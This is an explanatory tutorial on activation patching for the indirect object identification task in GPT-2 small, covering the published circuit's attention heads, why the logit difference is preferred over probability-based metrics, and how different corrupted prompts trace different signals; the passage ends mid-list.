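# Logit difference and corrupted prompts in activation patching on indirect object identification

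## The sentence task, the model and how patching works

Activation patching is a method for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on two nearly identical inputs, copies an internal value, called an activation, from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. If it changes a lot, the behaviour depends on information in the copied activation. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations inside it.

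Newcomers often learn patching on GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, using sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", which the model continues with "Mary". They try to find which of the model's 144 attention heads, the units that move information from one word to another, are responsible for that answer. To do this, they have to choose a way to score the output, a second prompt to compare with, a scale for the results, an order in which to go through the model's parts, and a direction in which to copy between the two prompts. These choices change which heads look important, so two students can both do the exercise properly and identify different heads.

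*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) set the task and traced the behaviour to 26 heads. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, later wrote a teaching notebook, *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, that reaches a rough version of this result more quickly. It uses TransformerLens, a software library for looking inside models of the GPT-2 type. The task also has an exercise set in ARENA, a bootcamp of four to five weeks for people who want to do technical AI safety work. Kaieda (2026), in *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, lists it as set 1.4.1 of the course material, which is free online. Because *Interpretability in the Wild* names the heads, students can check their results against it. Most of the skill lies in working out whether a mismatch comes from a mistake or from one of the choices described above.

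### The sentence and its roles

The task's full name is indirect object identification, or IOI. An opening clause introduces two people, and in the main clause one of them gives something to the other. The giver is the subject and the receiver is the indirect object. Four places in the sentence have names of their own:

- IO is the indirect object's name, "Mary".
- S1 is the first mention of the subject, "John".
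- S2 is the second mention of the subject, again "John".
- END is the last word of the prompt, "to", where the model makes its prediction.

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In this sentence, each word is one token, as is the comma. Nanda also adds a start-of-text marker at the front because GPT-2 behaves more steadily with one. The prompt is then 15 tokens long. Counting from zero, S1 is at position 2, IO at 4, S2 at 10 and END, the final "to", at 14. Patching copies values position by position, so the two prompts need the same number of tokens, with their names at the same positions. The standard datasets therefore use only single-token names.

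The two names can come in either order. If A stands for the indirect object and B for the subject, and the answer is included at the end, "John and Mary ... John ... Mary" has the pattern BABA and "Mary and John ... John ... Mary" has the pattern ABBA. Wang and colleagues used both orders, with 15 sentence templates and 100 first names. A dataset with only BABA sentences would be a poor test, because a model could get every one right by repeating the second name.

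GPT-2 small is good at the task. Wang and colleagues found that it rated the indirect object above the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences. The average probability of the indirect object was only 49%, but much of the remaining probability falls on continuations that are good English and don't involve choosing between the two people. On a similar sentence about a bottle of milk, for example, Nanda's notebook shows "Mary" at 70%, with "the", "John" and "them" at 4% to 5% each. The usual measure for the task therefore compares only the two names. This measure, the logit difference, is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

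A simple rule solves every sentence of this kind, which is to list the names so far, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left. The rule doesn't use grammar, and GPT-2 small seems to rely on something close to it. Wang and colleagues inserted a short sentence that repeated the indirect object's name, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two clauses. The model then ranked the subject's name above the indirect object's in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated the subject's name instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

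### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads followed by an MLP, a small feed-forward network. What connects them is the residual stream, a running vector of 768 numbers at each token position. The vector starts as the sum of two embeddings, one for the token and one for its position, and each layer adds to it twice:

1. stream after attention = stream + the sum of the 12 head outputs
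2. stream after MLP = stream after attention + MLP output

Each part of the model only adds to the stream, so a later part can cancel an earlier vector by adding another, but can't erase it. After the last layer, the model rescales the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix to get logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit has a higher probability of coming next. The IOI task uses only the logits at END.

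An attention head works in two fairly separate steps. It first compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each position it can attend to, and turns the matches into weights that add up to one. It then uses those weights to take a weighted average of the value vectors from the same positions, and writes the result into the stream at the current position. "Attending to Mary" means giving most of the weight to the position of "Mary". An MLP works on one position at a time, so only attention heads can carry information about the names to END, which is why the exercise concentrates on them.

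The usual shorthand for a head gives its layer and its number within that layer, both counted from zero. L9H9, which the paper writes as 9.9, is head 9 of layer 9.

GPT-2 uses causal masking, so each position can attend only to itself and to earlier positions. At S1, the model therefore has no information about whether "John" will appear again. S2 is the first position where it can distinguish the repeated name from the one that isn't repeated. Causal masking also limits where patching can have an effect. If two prompts are identical up to position 9 and first differ at position 10, then every activation at positions 0 to 9 is the same in both runs, in every layer, and copying one of them across changes nothing.

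### Three runs of the model

A basic patching experiment on the "John and Mary" sentence goes as follows.

1. **The clean run.** Give the model the clean prompt, "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", and store all its activations. The model favours "Mary". In the TransformerLens notebook the logit difference on this prompt is 3.34.
2. **The corrupted run.** Give it an altered prompt that calls for a different answer. Here that is "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to", in which only S2 has changed. The model now favours "John", and the same subtraction, still "Mary" minus "John", gives −3.20.
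3. **The patched run.** Give it the corrupted prompt again, but stop at one chosen activation, overwrite it with the value stored from the clean run, and let the model finish. Then read the logits at END.

Suppose the chosen activation is the output of L9H9 at END. The patched run is identical to the corrupted run until layer 9, where L9H9's output is replaced with its output from the clean run. The other 11 heads in that layer keep their corrupted-run outputs. Later components, starting with the layer's MLP, recompute their outputs from the altered residual stream. If the logit difference stays near −3.20, the clean output of L9H9 is not enough to shift the answer by itself. A rise towards 3.34 means that this output carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Patching some heads on this task lowers the difference below −3.20.

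Each patched run tests one activation, so a full search repeats the third step many times. Testing every head takes 144 patched runs. Testing the residual stream at each of the 15 positions at the start of every layer takes 180. Nanda averages over eight prompts so that the quirks of a single sentence don't determine the result.

The two prompts are nearly identical because this helps isolate how GPT-2 small chooses between John and Mary. The model also has to work out, for example, that a person is likely to come next and that a name fits better than "her" or "the". *How to think about activation patching* points out that most of this other computation is the same whichever name is the indirect object. Copying those activations from one run to the other makes no difference, so that computation doesn't show up in the results. Patching therefore misses anything the two prompts share, including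 parts the task needs, such as whatever identifies "John" and "Mary" as names. Which parts it misses depends on how the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one.

Denoising, the method used here, copies activations from the clean run into the corrupted run to find which ones restore the behaviour. Noising copies them in the other direction to find which ones break it.

### The published circuit

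Interpretability researchers use the word circuit for the subset of a model's parts that carries out a behaviour. Wang and colleagues sorted the heads of the IOI circuit into seven classes:

| Class | Heads | Job |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | L2H2, L4H11 | At the token after S1, record which token came just before |
| Duplicate token | L0H1, L3H0, (L0H10) | At S2, attend to S1 and signal that the name is a repeat |
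| Induction | L5H5, L6H9, (L5H8, L5H9) | At S2, attend to the token after S1 and give the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Carry the signal from S2 to END and turn the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | At END, attend to IO and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | L10H7, L11H10 | At END, attend to IO and lower its logit |
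| Backup name mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | Mostly stand in for the name movers when a researcher disables those |

The heads in brackets are ones whose attention is more diffuse, and the paper calls them "fuzzy".

In the example sentence, the chain starts at position 3, the word "and" after the first "John", where the previous token heads leave a record of "John". At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend directly to the first "John", while the induction heads attend to the "and" after it. Induction heads ordinarily continue repeated text: when "A B" has occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they use the record left by the previous token heads to find the earlier "B" and predict it. The IOI circuit uses the fact that the induction heads found a match and the position of that match, but not their prediction of "and".

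The S-inhibition heads then bring this information to END. On average, 0.51 of their attention from END goes to S2. Their output includes both the repeated name and the location of its first mention, and Wang and colleagues found that the location has the larger effect. The heads' output enters the queries of the name movers and steers them away from "John", which leaves "Mary".

The evidence is strongest for the name movers. On average they put 0.59 of their attention on IO. Wang and colleagues also simulated what each of these heads would write if it attended entirely to a given name. That name was among the top five logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers pass the same test with the sign reversed. It is unclear why a model would have heads that work against the right answer, but Wang and colleagues guess that they hedge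 the prediction, which limits the loss when the model is wrong.

Versions of *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2023) differ on the number of heads. The ICLR conference abstract gives 28. The table follows the version with 26, which lists every head by class. Nanda notes that one revision added L9H0 to the backup heads and removed L11H3, so older diagrams may not match. His notebook mistakenly gives L5H0 as an induction head at one point, but its patching results and the paper both have L5H5.

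A student's results from the basic three-run procedure need not show all 26 heads on the list, because Wang and colleagues used a different method and different corrupted prompts. They mainly used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes to later parts of the model, whereas basic patching counts every route at once. Their corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. Nanda's patching found heads in the early, middle and late parts of the circuit but missed the backup name movers.

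The circuit is only part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues replaced every other head by its average output, the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference, which is a good score. But they also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and for some sets the gap was nearly as large as the original logit difference. They left the MLPs in place throughout, although removing just the first MLP makes the model prefer the wrong name.

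Circuit membership is least certain for the backup heads. The paper kept those with an effect above 2%, a cut-off it calls arbitrary. In one test, removing L11H9 lowered the logit difference only from 0.45 to 0.41, so a student who doesn't find that head misses very little.

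## Measuring the answer with the logit difference

A patched run produces about 50,000 logits at END, which the experimenter has to reduce to a single number. The logit difference does this by subtracting the logit of the subject's name from the logit of the indirect object's name, so a positive value means that the model gives the correct name the higher logit. Wang and colleagues scored the task this way, and Munigety (2026) uses the same definition in *From Correlation to Cause*.

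One easy coding mistake is to look up "Mary" instead of " Mary", since GPT-2's tokens for these names include the preceding space. Another is to swap the names when scoring the corrupted prompt. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) states the usual convention of taking both names from the clean prompt and keeping them for both runs. The right answer to the corrupted prompt "John and Mary ... Mary" is "John", so a student might switch to "John" minus "Mary". The corrupted run would then score +3.20 instead of −3.20, which is so close to the clean run's 3.34 that there is almost no gap for a patch to close.

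### From logits to probabilities

A model turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

P(Mary) = e^logit(Mary) / Z

Here Z is the sum of e^logit over every token in the vocabulary, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula for John has the same Z, so dividing one by the other removes it:

P(Mary) / P(John) = e^(logit(Mary) − logit(John))

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides shows that the logit difference is the log of the ratio of the two probabilities. This equals the difference between the two log probabilities, so the "logprob difference" reported in some papers is the same metric.

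The TransformerLens notebook prints the numbers needed to check this. For its sentence about the bottle of milk, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, and e^2.74 is about 15.5. The ratio of the probabilities is about 15.4, and the small gap comes from rounding the logits.

Because Z cancels, the logit difference is unaffected by two things. The first is the arbitrary baseline of the logits. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, so a logit of 18.09 means nothing by itself. The second is how much probability goes to other tokens, such as "the" or "them". "Mary" and "John" together have 74.6% of the probability in this example, and the logit difference depends only on the fraction of that which goes to "Mary", 93.9%.

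Using the logit difference keeps parts of the model that promote names in general out of the result. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a head that raises the logits of all names equally. Such a head may well be necessary for completing the sentence, but it doesn't help pick out the indirect object. It could greatly change the probability of "Mary" without changing the logit difference.

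### One direction in the residual stream

The logit difference also fits the way GPT-2 builds its output. To get the logit of a token, the model takes the dot product of the final residual stream vector with a vector for that token. The difference between two logits is therefore a dot product with one fixed vector, the one for "Mary" minus the one for "John". Call it d. Since the residual stream is a sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs, the logit difference splits into the same parts:

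logit difference = (embeddings · d + sum of head outputs · d + sum of MLP outputs · d) / s + a constant

In this formula, s is the standard deviation of the vector's entries. LayerNorm centres the vector and divides it by s before the model computes the logits. If s stays at the value it had in the original run, each head's share is its output times d, divided by s. Researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

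Nanda's notebook applies direct logit attribution to eight sentences. Almost all of the logit difference comes from the attention heads in layer 9, and later attention layers reduce it. L9H6 and L9H9 make the largest positive contributions, while L10H7 and L11H10 make the largest negative ones. L10H7 alone shifts the odds towards the wrong name by a factor of about 7, or roughly 1.9 logits. The calculation needs only one run and no corrupted prompt, but it counts only what a head writes directly into the output. It misses most of the influence of the S-inhibition heads, which work by changing where the name movers attend, so finding those heads requires patching.

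Holding s fixed is an approximation, because removing a head would also change s. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 small. They compared each head's attributed contribution with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and reapplied LayerNorm. The two differed by 49% of the average true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. In a version of the model retrained to work without LayerNorm, the error was zero. They used ordinary text and a single token's logit, so the figure doesn't apply directly to the difference between two names, but it's still a good reason not to rely much on small differences between heads in an attribution plot. Patching avoids this error because the patched run recomputes LayerNorm.

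The additive structure also matters for patching. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) imagine a component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1. It adds 1 to the logit difference on every IOI sentence, regardless of the other components. But its effect on the probability of "Mary" depends on the starting probability, as with any fixed change to a logit. For example, adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.2% to about 1.5%, but raises a probability of 50% to 88%. Ranking heads by their effect on probability therefore partly reflects the starting probability.

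### Running every sentence with both answers

GPT-2 small prefers some names to others before it has read anything. Nanda found that a constant in the final LayerNorm raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", probably because "John" is the more common word. This lowers the logit difference by 1 when "Mary" is the answer and raises it by 1 when "John" is. His dataset therefore includes each sentence twice, once with each person as the giver, so that the constant cancels in the average. The results for the eight prompts were:

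| First clause | S2 | Answer | Logit difference | Mean of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | John | Mary | 3.34 | 3.27 |
| John and Mary | Mary | John | 3.20 | |
| Tom and James | James | Tom | 2.71 | 3.25 |
| Tom and James | Tom | James | 3.80 | |
| Dan and Sid | Sid | Dan | 1.72 | 3.50 |
| Dan and Sid | Dan | Sid | 5.28 | |
| Martin and Amy | Amy | Martin | 2.60 | 4.18 |
| Martin and Amy | Martin | Amy | 5.77 | |

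The individual logit differences range from 1.72 to 5.77, so the right name is between 6 and 320 times as likely as the wrong one. The pair means range only from 3.25 to 4.18, so much of the spread comes from which of the two people is the answer.

The preference for "John" can't be the whole explanation, because by itself it would make the second row 2 logits higher than the first, and the second row is slightly lower. In all four pairs, the higher value belongs to the sentence whose answer is the second name in the first clause. The model may do better on these sentences, but each pair of names appears in only one order, so these eight prompts can't separate an effect of position from a preference for particular names. A student could separate them by adding the same sentences with "Mary and John" at the start.

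The eight logit differences average 3.55, and Wang and colleagues got an average of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The eight values vary widely, so the close match is partly luck. Munigety got an average of 3.73 on a small batch built from 16 names. A student who gets an average between 3 and 4 has no reason to worry.

GPT-2 does much worse with some names. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, covers all of the roughly 9 million BABA sentences that the original templates, places, objects and names can produce. When "Lisa" is the subject and "Katie" the indirect object, the average logit difference is 0.02, with a standard deviation of 1.19, so the model is close to guessing. The average for "Lisa" with other indirect objects is about 1.8, so the post overstates the problem when its summary says that GPT-2 doesn't do the task for Lisa. But a student who chose Lisa and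 Katie would have almost no behaviour to explain, so it's worth printing the logit difference for each prompt before patching.

### How the other metrics behave

The table below shows how several metrics change when the logits of one or both names in the bottle of milk sentence change by 1 and all other logits stay the same. The figures are calculated from the probabilities in Nanda's notebook. KL divergence, in the last column, measures how far the next-token distribution has moved from the original.

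| Change | Logit difference | P(Mary) | Log P(Mary) | Rank of "Mary" | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 70.1% | −0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| Both names +1 | 2.74 | 83.5% | −0.18 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Mary +1 | 3.74 | 86.4% | −0.15 | 1 | 0.09 |
| John −1 | 3.74 | 72.1% | −0.33 | 1 | 0.02 |
| Mary −1 | 1.74 | 46.3% | −0.77 | 1 | 0.12 |

**Probability** rises almost as much when both names gain as when only "Mary" does, so it can't distinguish a head that chooses between the names from one that promotes names in general. It also barely changes when the logit for "John" falls by one, although pushing down the wrong name is part of how GPT-2 could solve the task. Probability also exaggerates changes in the middle of its range and shrinks those near zero and one, which can make an effect look more concentrated than it is. Zhang and Nanda found an example when they patched MLP outputs in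 GPT-2 XL, a larger model, on prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The total effect at the last token of the landmark's name was 4.33 times the total at its middle tokens when measured with probability, but 1.22 times when measured with the logit difference.

**Log probability** does better when the right answer is unlikely, since adding 1 to that answer's logit adds nearly 1 to its log probability. Heimersheim and Nanda think it's broadly a good metric. But it flattens as the probability approaches one. In the table, raising the logit of "Mary" by 1 adds 0.21 to the log probability, while lowering it by 1 subtracts 0.41. Log probability also rises when both names become more likely.

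**Rank** doesn't change in any row, though the probability of "Mary" varies from 46% to 86%. Accuracy has the same weakness, because both change only when one token overtakes another. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what the model needs, patching them one at a time may never change the rank, and they all look unimportant. If the model is already close to the point where the rank changes, patching one head can be enough to change it, and that head can look solely responsible. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend such measures for checking whether a finished circuit gets the answer right, but advise against them for the first search.

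**KL divergence** counts changes to every token, so the "both names" row scores nearly as high as the "Mary +1" row. It also gives similar scores to raising and lowering "Mary". In patching, researchers usually measure the distance to the clean run's output, which gives the result a direction because a useful patch reduces that distance. Using the corrupted run as the only reference is riskier. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how models refuse requests, points out that a component can then score highly by moving the output away from both the corrupted and the clean outputs. It tests a version that uses both references, and the results differ only marginally from those with the logit difference. KL divergence is the better choice when the researcher wants to explain the model's full output, but most of that output is irrelevant to the question IOI studies ask.

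Researchers who have made the same comparison outside IOI have usually reached the same conclusion. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares sets of words for living and non-living things, uses the average logit difference partly because the probability-based scores were compressed into a narrow range. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the difference between two probabilities for tasks where logits alone could mislead. They could mislead in IOI too. If a patch lowered the logits of both names by 5, the logit difference in the milk sentence would still be 2.74, even though the probability of "Mary" would fall from 70% to under 2% and the model would no longer predict either name.

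### How probability hides a negative head

Zhang and Nanda's work on IOI gives the clearest evidence against using probability as the metric. They corrupted 500 clean prompts with the S2 swap, which replaces only the second "John" with "Mary". They then patched each head in turn and counted it as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

When probability is the metric, a head's effect is the probability of "Mary" in the patched run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The correct answer to the corrupted prompt is "John", so the probability of "Mary" has already fallen to about 0.03. Because a probability can't go below zero, even the most harmful head can't have an effect below about −0.03.

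The average effect was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cut-off for a negative head was 0.003 − 2 × 0.015 = −0.027. To meet it, a head would have to reduce the probability of "Mary" from 0.03 to 0.003 or less. L11H10, one of the two negative name movers in the published circuit, scored −0.022. On these averages, it reduced the probability of "Mary" by nearly three quarters, from 0.03 to about 0.008, but still missed the cut-off. The logit difference has no lower bound, and the same experiment detected both L11H10 and the other negative name mover, L10H7, when it used that metric.

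Two further tests support this explanation. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted S2 by adding random noise to its embedding instead of swapping the name, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was 0.13. This left the probability more room to fall, and using it as the metric revealed both negative heads. When they used the ABC prompt, which replaces all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" was only 0.0005. The probability metric then missed both heads, but the logit difference could still detect them.

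A probability plot with no negative heads is weak evidence that the model has none. Before trusting the plot, a student should check the probability of the clean answer in the corrupted run. If it is already near zero, the plot could not have shown even a strong negative head.

### When the wrong answer gets worse

The logit difference has its own weakness, because it can rise when the "Mary" logit rises or when the "John" logit falls. In the metrics table, raising the "Mary" logit by 1 and lowering the "John" logit by 1 both give 3.74. Researchers sometimes want to count both changes, since turning the model away from "John" is a real part of the mechanism. But a patch can also lower the "John" logit just by damaging the model.

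Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular risk when patching into a corrupted run, because that run strongly favours the wrong name. For the "John and Mary" pair, the logit difference is −3.20 in the corrupted run and 3.34 in the clean run. If a patch disrupts the model so badly that it gives every token the same probability, the logit difference becomes 0, which is almost halfway from the corrupted value to the clean one. The plot would then show a strong positive effect even though the patch restored nothing.

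The remedy is to print the log probabilities of the two names separately for every patch that looks important. Log probabilities are easier to compare than raw logits, which can all shift together. If the log probability of "Mary" rises and that of "John" falls, the patch is moving the model towards the clean answer. If "John" falls, "Mary" stays the same and the probability spreads over unrelated words, damage is the more likely explanation. Once the model has run, computing several metrics takes almost no extra computation. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest keeping the metrics in one table, with a row for each patch and a column for each metric. They trust the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

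### Why reported accuracies differ

Published accuracies for GPT-2 small on IOI range from about 80% to 100%, mainly because researchers define a correct answer differently.

Most of the high figures come from comparing only the two names. A sentence counts as correct if the logit difference is positive, meaning that the indirect object's logit is above the subject's. The 99.3% from Wang and colleagues uses this rule. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) also uses it and reports 884 errors in 100,000 sentences, an accuracy of 99.1%. The LessWrong count of all BABA sentences gives 98.7%, and Munigety reports 100% on his small batch. These figures agree well, given that the sentences differ.

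Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, report 79.7% accuracy on 300 prompts. They let the model write the next three tokens, always taking the most likely one, and compared the first word-like token with the indirect object's name. Under this rule, "the" or "them" counts as an error even if the model puts "Mary" far above "John". They describe their result as within the range that Wang and colleagues reported, but the 99.3% in that study measures how often the model ranks the indirect object above the subject. The study's 49% average probability for the indirect object is a closer comparison, since at that average another word could often come first.

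Most of the errors came from sentences about one object. The model failed on 42 of the 45 sentences in which the subject gave someone "the keys", and on 19 of the other 255. Moghadasi and Ghaderi first suspected a feature inside the model that responds to cryptographic keys. When they removed it, accuracy on those sentences went from 6.7% to 4.4%, so the feature doesn't explain the failures. It seems more likely that the model predicts "the" after "gave the keys to", as in "the keys to the house". A positive logit difference on those sentences would show that the model still identifies the indirect object but gives another continuation a higher logit.

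The two-name rule is the right one for the patching exercise because, like the logit difference, it compares only the two names. A student whose code gives 80% should check the scoring rule before looking for a fault in the model or the prompts.

High accuracy and a good average are weak evidence about the sentences the model gets wrong. Zhang and colleagues kept the circuit's 26 published heads and replaced the outputs of all the others with averages. On a scale from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for the full model, the circuit's mean logit difference was 0.956. It gave the same answer as the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those it got wrong. Fewer than 1% of the sentences were in the second group, so the mismatch barely affects the average. Patching results averaged over a batch have the same limitation. They describe how GPT-2 small usually gets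 to "Mary", and a sentence where it prefers "John" needs separate analysis.

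## Writing the corrupted prompt

Since patching misses whatever the two prompts share, the corrupted prompt determines what an experiment can trace. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds components that respond differently to Merkel and Biden, but not components that only detect a political leader or only identify the answer as a country.

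The obvious edits to the IOI sentence change its names. Several of these edits look almost the same but affect different things inside the model.

### Three ways to swap two names

In "John and Mary ... John", the repeated name is "John", its first mention is at position 2, and the right answer is "Mary". Each way of swapping the names changes a different combination of these three facts.

| Prompt | Text | Positions edited | Repeated name | Its first position | Right answer |
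|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | John and Mary ... John | none | John | 2 | Mary |
| S2 swap | John and Mary ... Mary | 10 | Mary (changed) | 4 (changed) | John (changed) |
| Name exchange | Mary and John ... Mary | 2, 4, 10 | Mary (changed) | 2 (same) | John (changed) |
| Order swap | Mary and John ... John | 2, 4 | John (same) | 4 (changed) | Mary (same) |

Only these four sentences name both people in the first clause and repeat one of them at S2. The name exchange followed by the order swap gives the S2 swap.

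The S2 swap edits only one token but changes all three facts. The repeated name is now "Mary", which first appears at position 4. This change of position is easy to overlook because the first clause stays the same.

The order swap can be useful as a corrupted prompt because it changes the information the model uses to reach its answer, even though the right answer is still "Mary" and the logit difference has little room to change. The S-inhibition heads steer the name movers away from position 2 in the clean run and away from position 4, where "John" now is, in the order swap. If a researcher copies the heads' output from the order swap into the clean run, it steers the name movers away from "Mary", which is at position 4 in the clean sentence.

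The edited positions also limit where patching can have an effect. With the S2 swap, patching before position 10 has no effect, so it can't detect the previous token heads at position 3. The name exchange and the order swap both edit position 2, so patching can detect these heads.

### The token signal and the position signal

Wang and colleagues used these swaps to measure the two signals that the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers. The token signal is the repeated name, and it makes the name movers attend less to that name wherever it occurs. The position signal is the location of S1, and it makes them attend less to that location whatever name is there.

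To separate the two, they ran the model on altered sentences, took the outputs of all four S-inhibition heads, and patched them together into the run on the original sentence. They also used sentences with random names in the same pattern, which carry a token signal unrelated to either of the original names. The resulting logit differences were as follows, with examples adapted to the "John and Mary" sentence:

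| Source of the four heads' outputs | Example | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | John and Mary ... John | original | original | 3.55 | 3.30 |
| Random names | Alice and Bob ... Alice | unrelated | original | 2.45 | 2.31 |
| Name exchange | Mary and John ... Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 | 1.32 |
| Order swap | Mary and John ... John | original | reversed | −0.99 | −1.32 |
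| Random names, order swapped | Bob and Alice ... Alice | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 | −2.31 |
| S2 swap | John and Mary ... Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 | −3.30 |

Reversing the token signal alone halves the logit difference, lowering it by 1.78. Reversing the position signal alone lowers it by 4.54, so the model gives the wrong name a higher logit. Reversing both lowers it by 6.71, close to the sum of the two separate effects. The name movers then attend to S1 and copy "John".

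The last column comes from a formula that Wang and colleagues fitted to these results:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

Here "position" is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed one. "Token" is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the reversed name. The reported average error is 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are above the prediction, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant of that size would improve the fit. A constant contribution in favor of "Mary" is plausible, because everything that doesn't depend on the four heads keeps its clean value.

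It's less clear what the position signal contains. Wang and colleagues expect it to be mostly the distance between S1 and S2, which is 8 tokens in the clean sentence and 6 after an order swap. In one test, they took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2. The logit difference only rose from 3.56 to 3.57, so absolute position doesn't seem to matter.

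They also traced the position signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Patching the outputs of these heads from sentences with an altered position signal produced at least 88% of the drop they got from patching the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The duplicate token and induction heads should therefore look much less important with the name exchange than with the S2 swap, and this would not contradict the published circuit.

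### Prompts without a repeated name

All three swaps leave a repeated name in the prompt, so the model can still do the IOI task on the corrupted prompt. Zhang and Nanda point out that their corrupted prompts look like new samples from the clean dataset, so the model gets ordinary input in both runs. But a component that only detects whether some name is repeated may give the same output in both runs, and patching would then miss it. Finding such a component requires a corrupted prompt with no repeated name.

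| Corrupted prompt | Text | Positions edited | Repeated name | "Mary" available to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third name at S2 | John and Mary ... Alice | 10 | none | yes |
| New names at S1 and IO | Alice and Bob ... John | 2, 4 | none | no |
| ABC prompt | Alice and Bob ... Carol | 2, 4, 10 | none | no |
| Noise on S2 | John and Mary ... (noisy "John") | 10 | hidden by the noise | yes |

**Using a third name at S2** makes the smallest change. The first clause stays the same, but neither of its names is repeated, so the prompt doesn't indicate which one should come next. The S2 swap makes "John" the correct answer, whereas this prompt only removes the evidence for "Mary". A patch that restores the information that "John" is repeated can still raise the logit for "Mary" above the logit for "John", because both names are in the prompt for the name movers to copy.

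**New names at S1 and IO** also remove the repetition, since "John" now occurs only once, at S2, but they remove "Mary" from the sentence too. Patching the clean outputs of the S-inhibition heads into this prompt steers the name movers away from position 2, so they should attend to position 4 and copy "Bob". The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" may hardly change, even though the patched heads had their usual effect. Patching the clean output of a name mover would restore "Mary" directly. In denoising, this prompt should therefore give higher scores to heads that carry the answer than to heads that carry information about where to attend.

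**The ABC prompt** replaces all three names with unrelated ones, so it removes the clean names, the repetition and the position of the repeated name. The sentence stays grammatical, and a person's name is still a sensible continuation. The clean S-inhibition outputs have the same problem here, because position 4 has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy.

Wang and colleagues used ABC prompts for path patching and for knocking out heads. To knock out a head, they replaced its output with its average over many ABC prompts. Averaging over ordinary IOI prompts would have removed less information. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so a head that signals this repetition would give a similar output on all of them, and the average would still contain that signal. Averaging over ABC prompts removes the signal but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a head is outputting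 a name.

**Gaussian noise** corrupts the model's input without requiring a new prompt. Zhang and Nanda add random numbers to the embedding of S2, using a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. This helps with sentences that have no natural partner, but the noisy vector doesn't correspond to any word, and they find signs that the model's early heads stop working normally on it. The amount of noise is also hard to choose. The original "John" vector is still part of the sum, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise the model can sometimes recover the right completion. Noise also doesn't provide a second answer for the logit difference, so Zhang and Nanda use the one from the matching swap. They recommend replacing tokens instead of adding noise.

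A prompt with random names in the original pattern, such as "Alice and Bob ... Alice", falls between the swaps and the ABC prompt. It changes the names but keeps the repetition and its position, so the right answer becomes "Bob". This prompt is useful for finding where the model stores the names themselves.

### A mislabelled row in a published table

Heimersheim and Nanda list five kinds of corruption for the sentence "John and Mary ... John", each with an example and the property it traces. The list is a good starting point, but one row's label doesn't match its example.

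One label in the table describes changing the positions of the names "without changing which one is subject and indirect object", but its example, "Mary and John ... Mary", is the name exchange. Mary becomes the giver and John the receiver, so the roles change. The label fits the order swap, "Mary and John ... John", which isn't in the table.

The row's last column lists the traced property as the indirect object's value, not its position, which matches the example but not the label. A student who builds the prompt from the label gets the order swap, which traces position, and would then mistake position effects for value effects. The simplest correction is to keep the example and relabel the row as exchanging the two names everywhere.

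The other four rows match their examples, with some qualifications:

- The row for the S2 swap refers to changing the "direct and indirect object". The direct object is the bottle of milk, so this should be "subject and indirect object".
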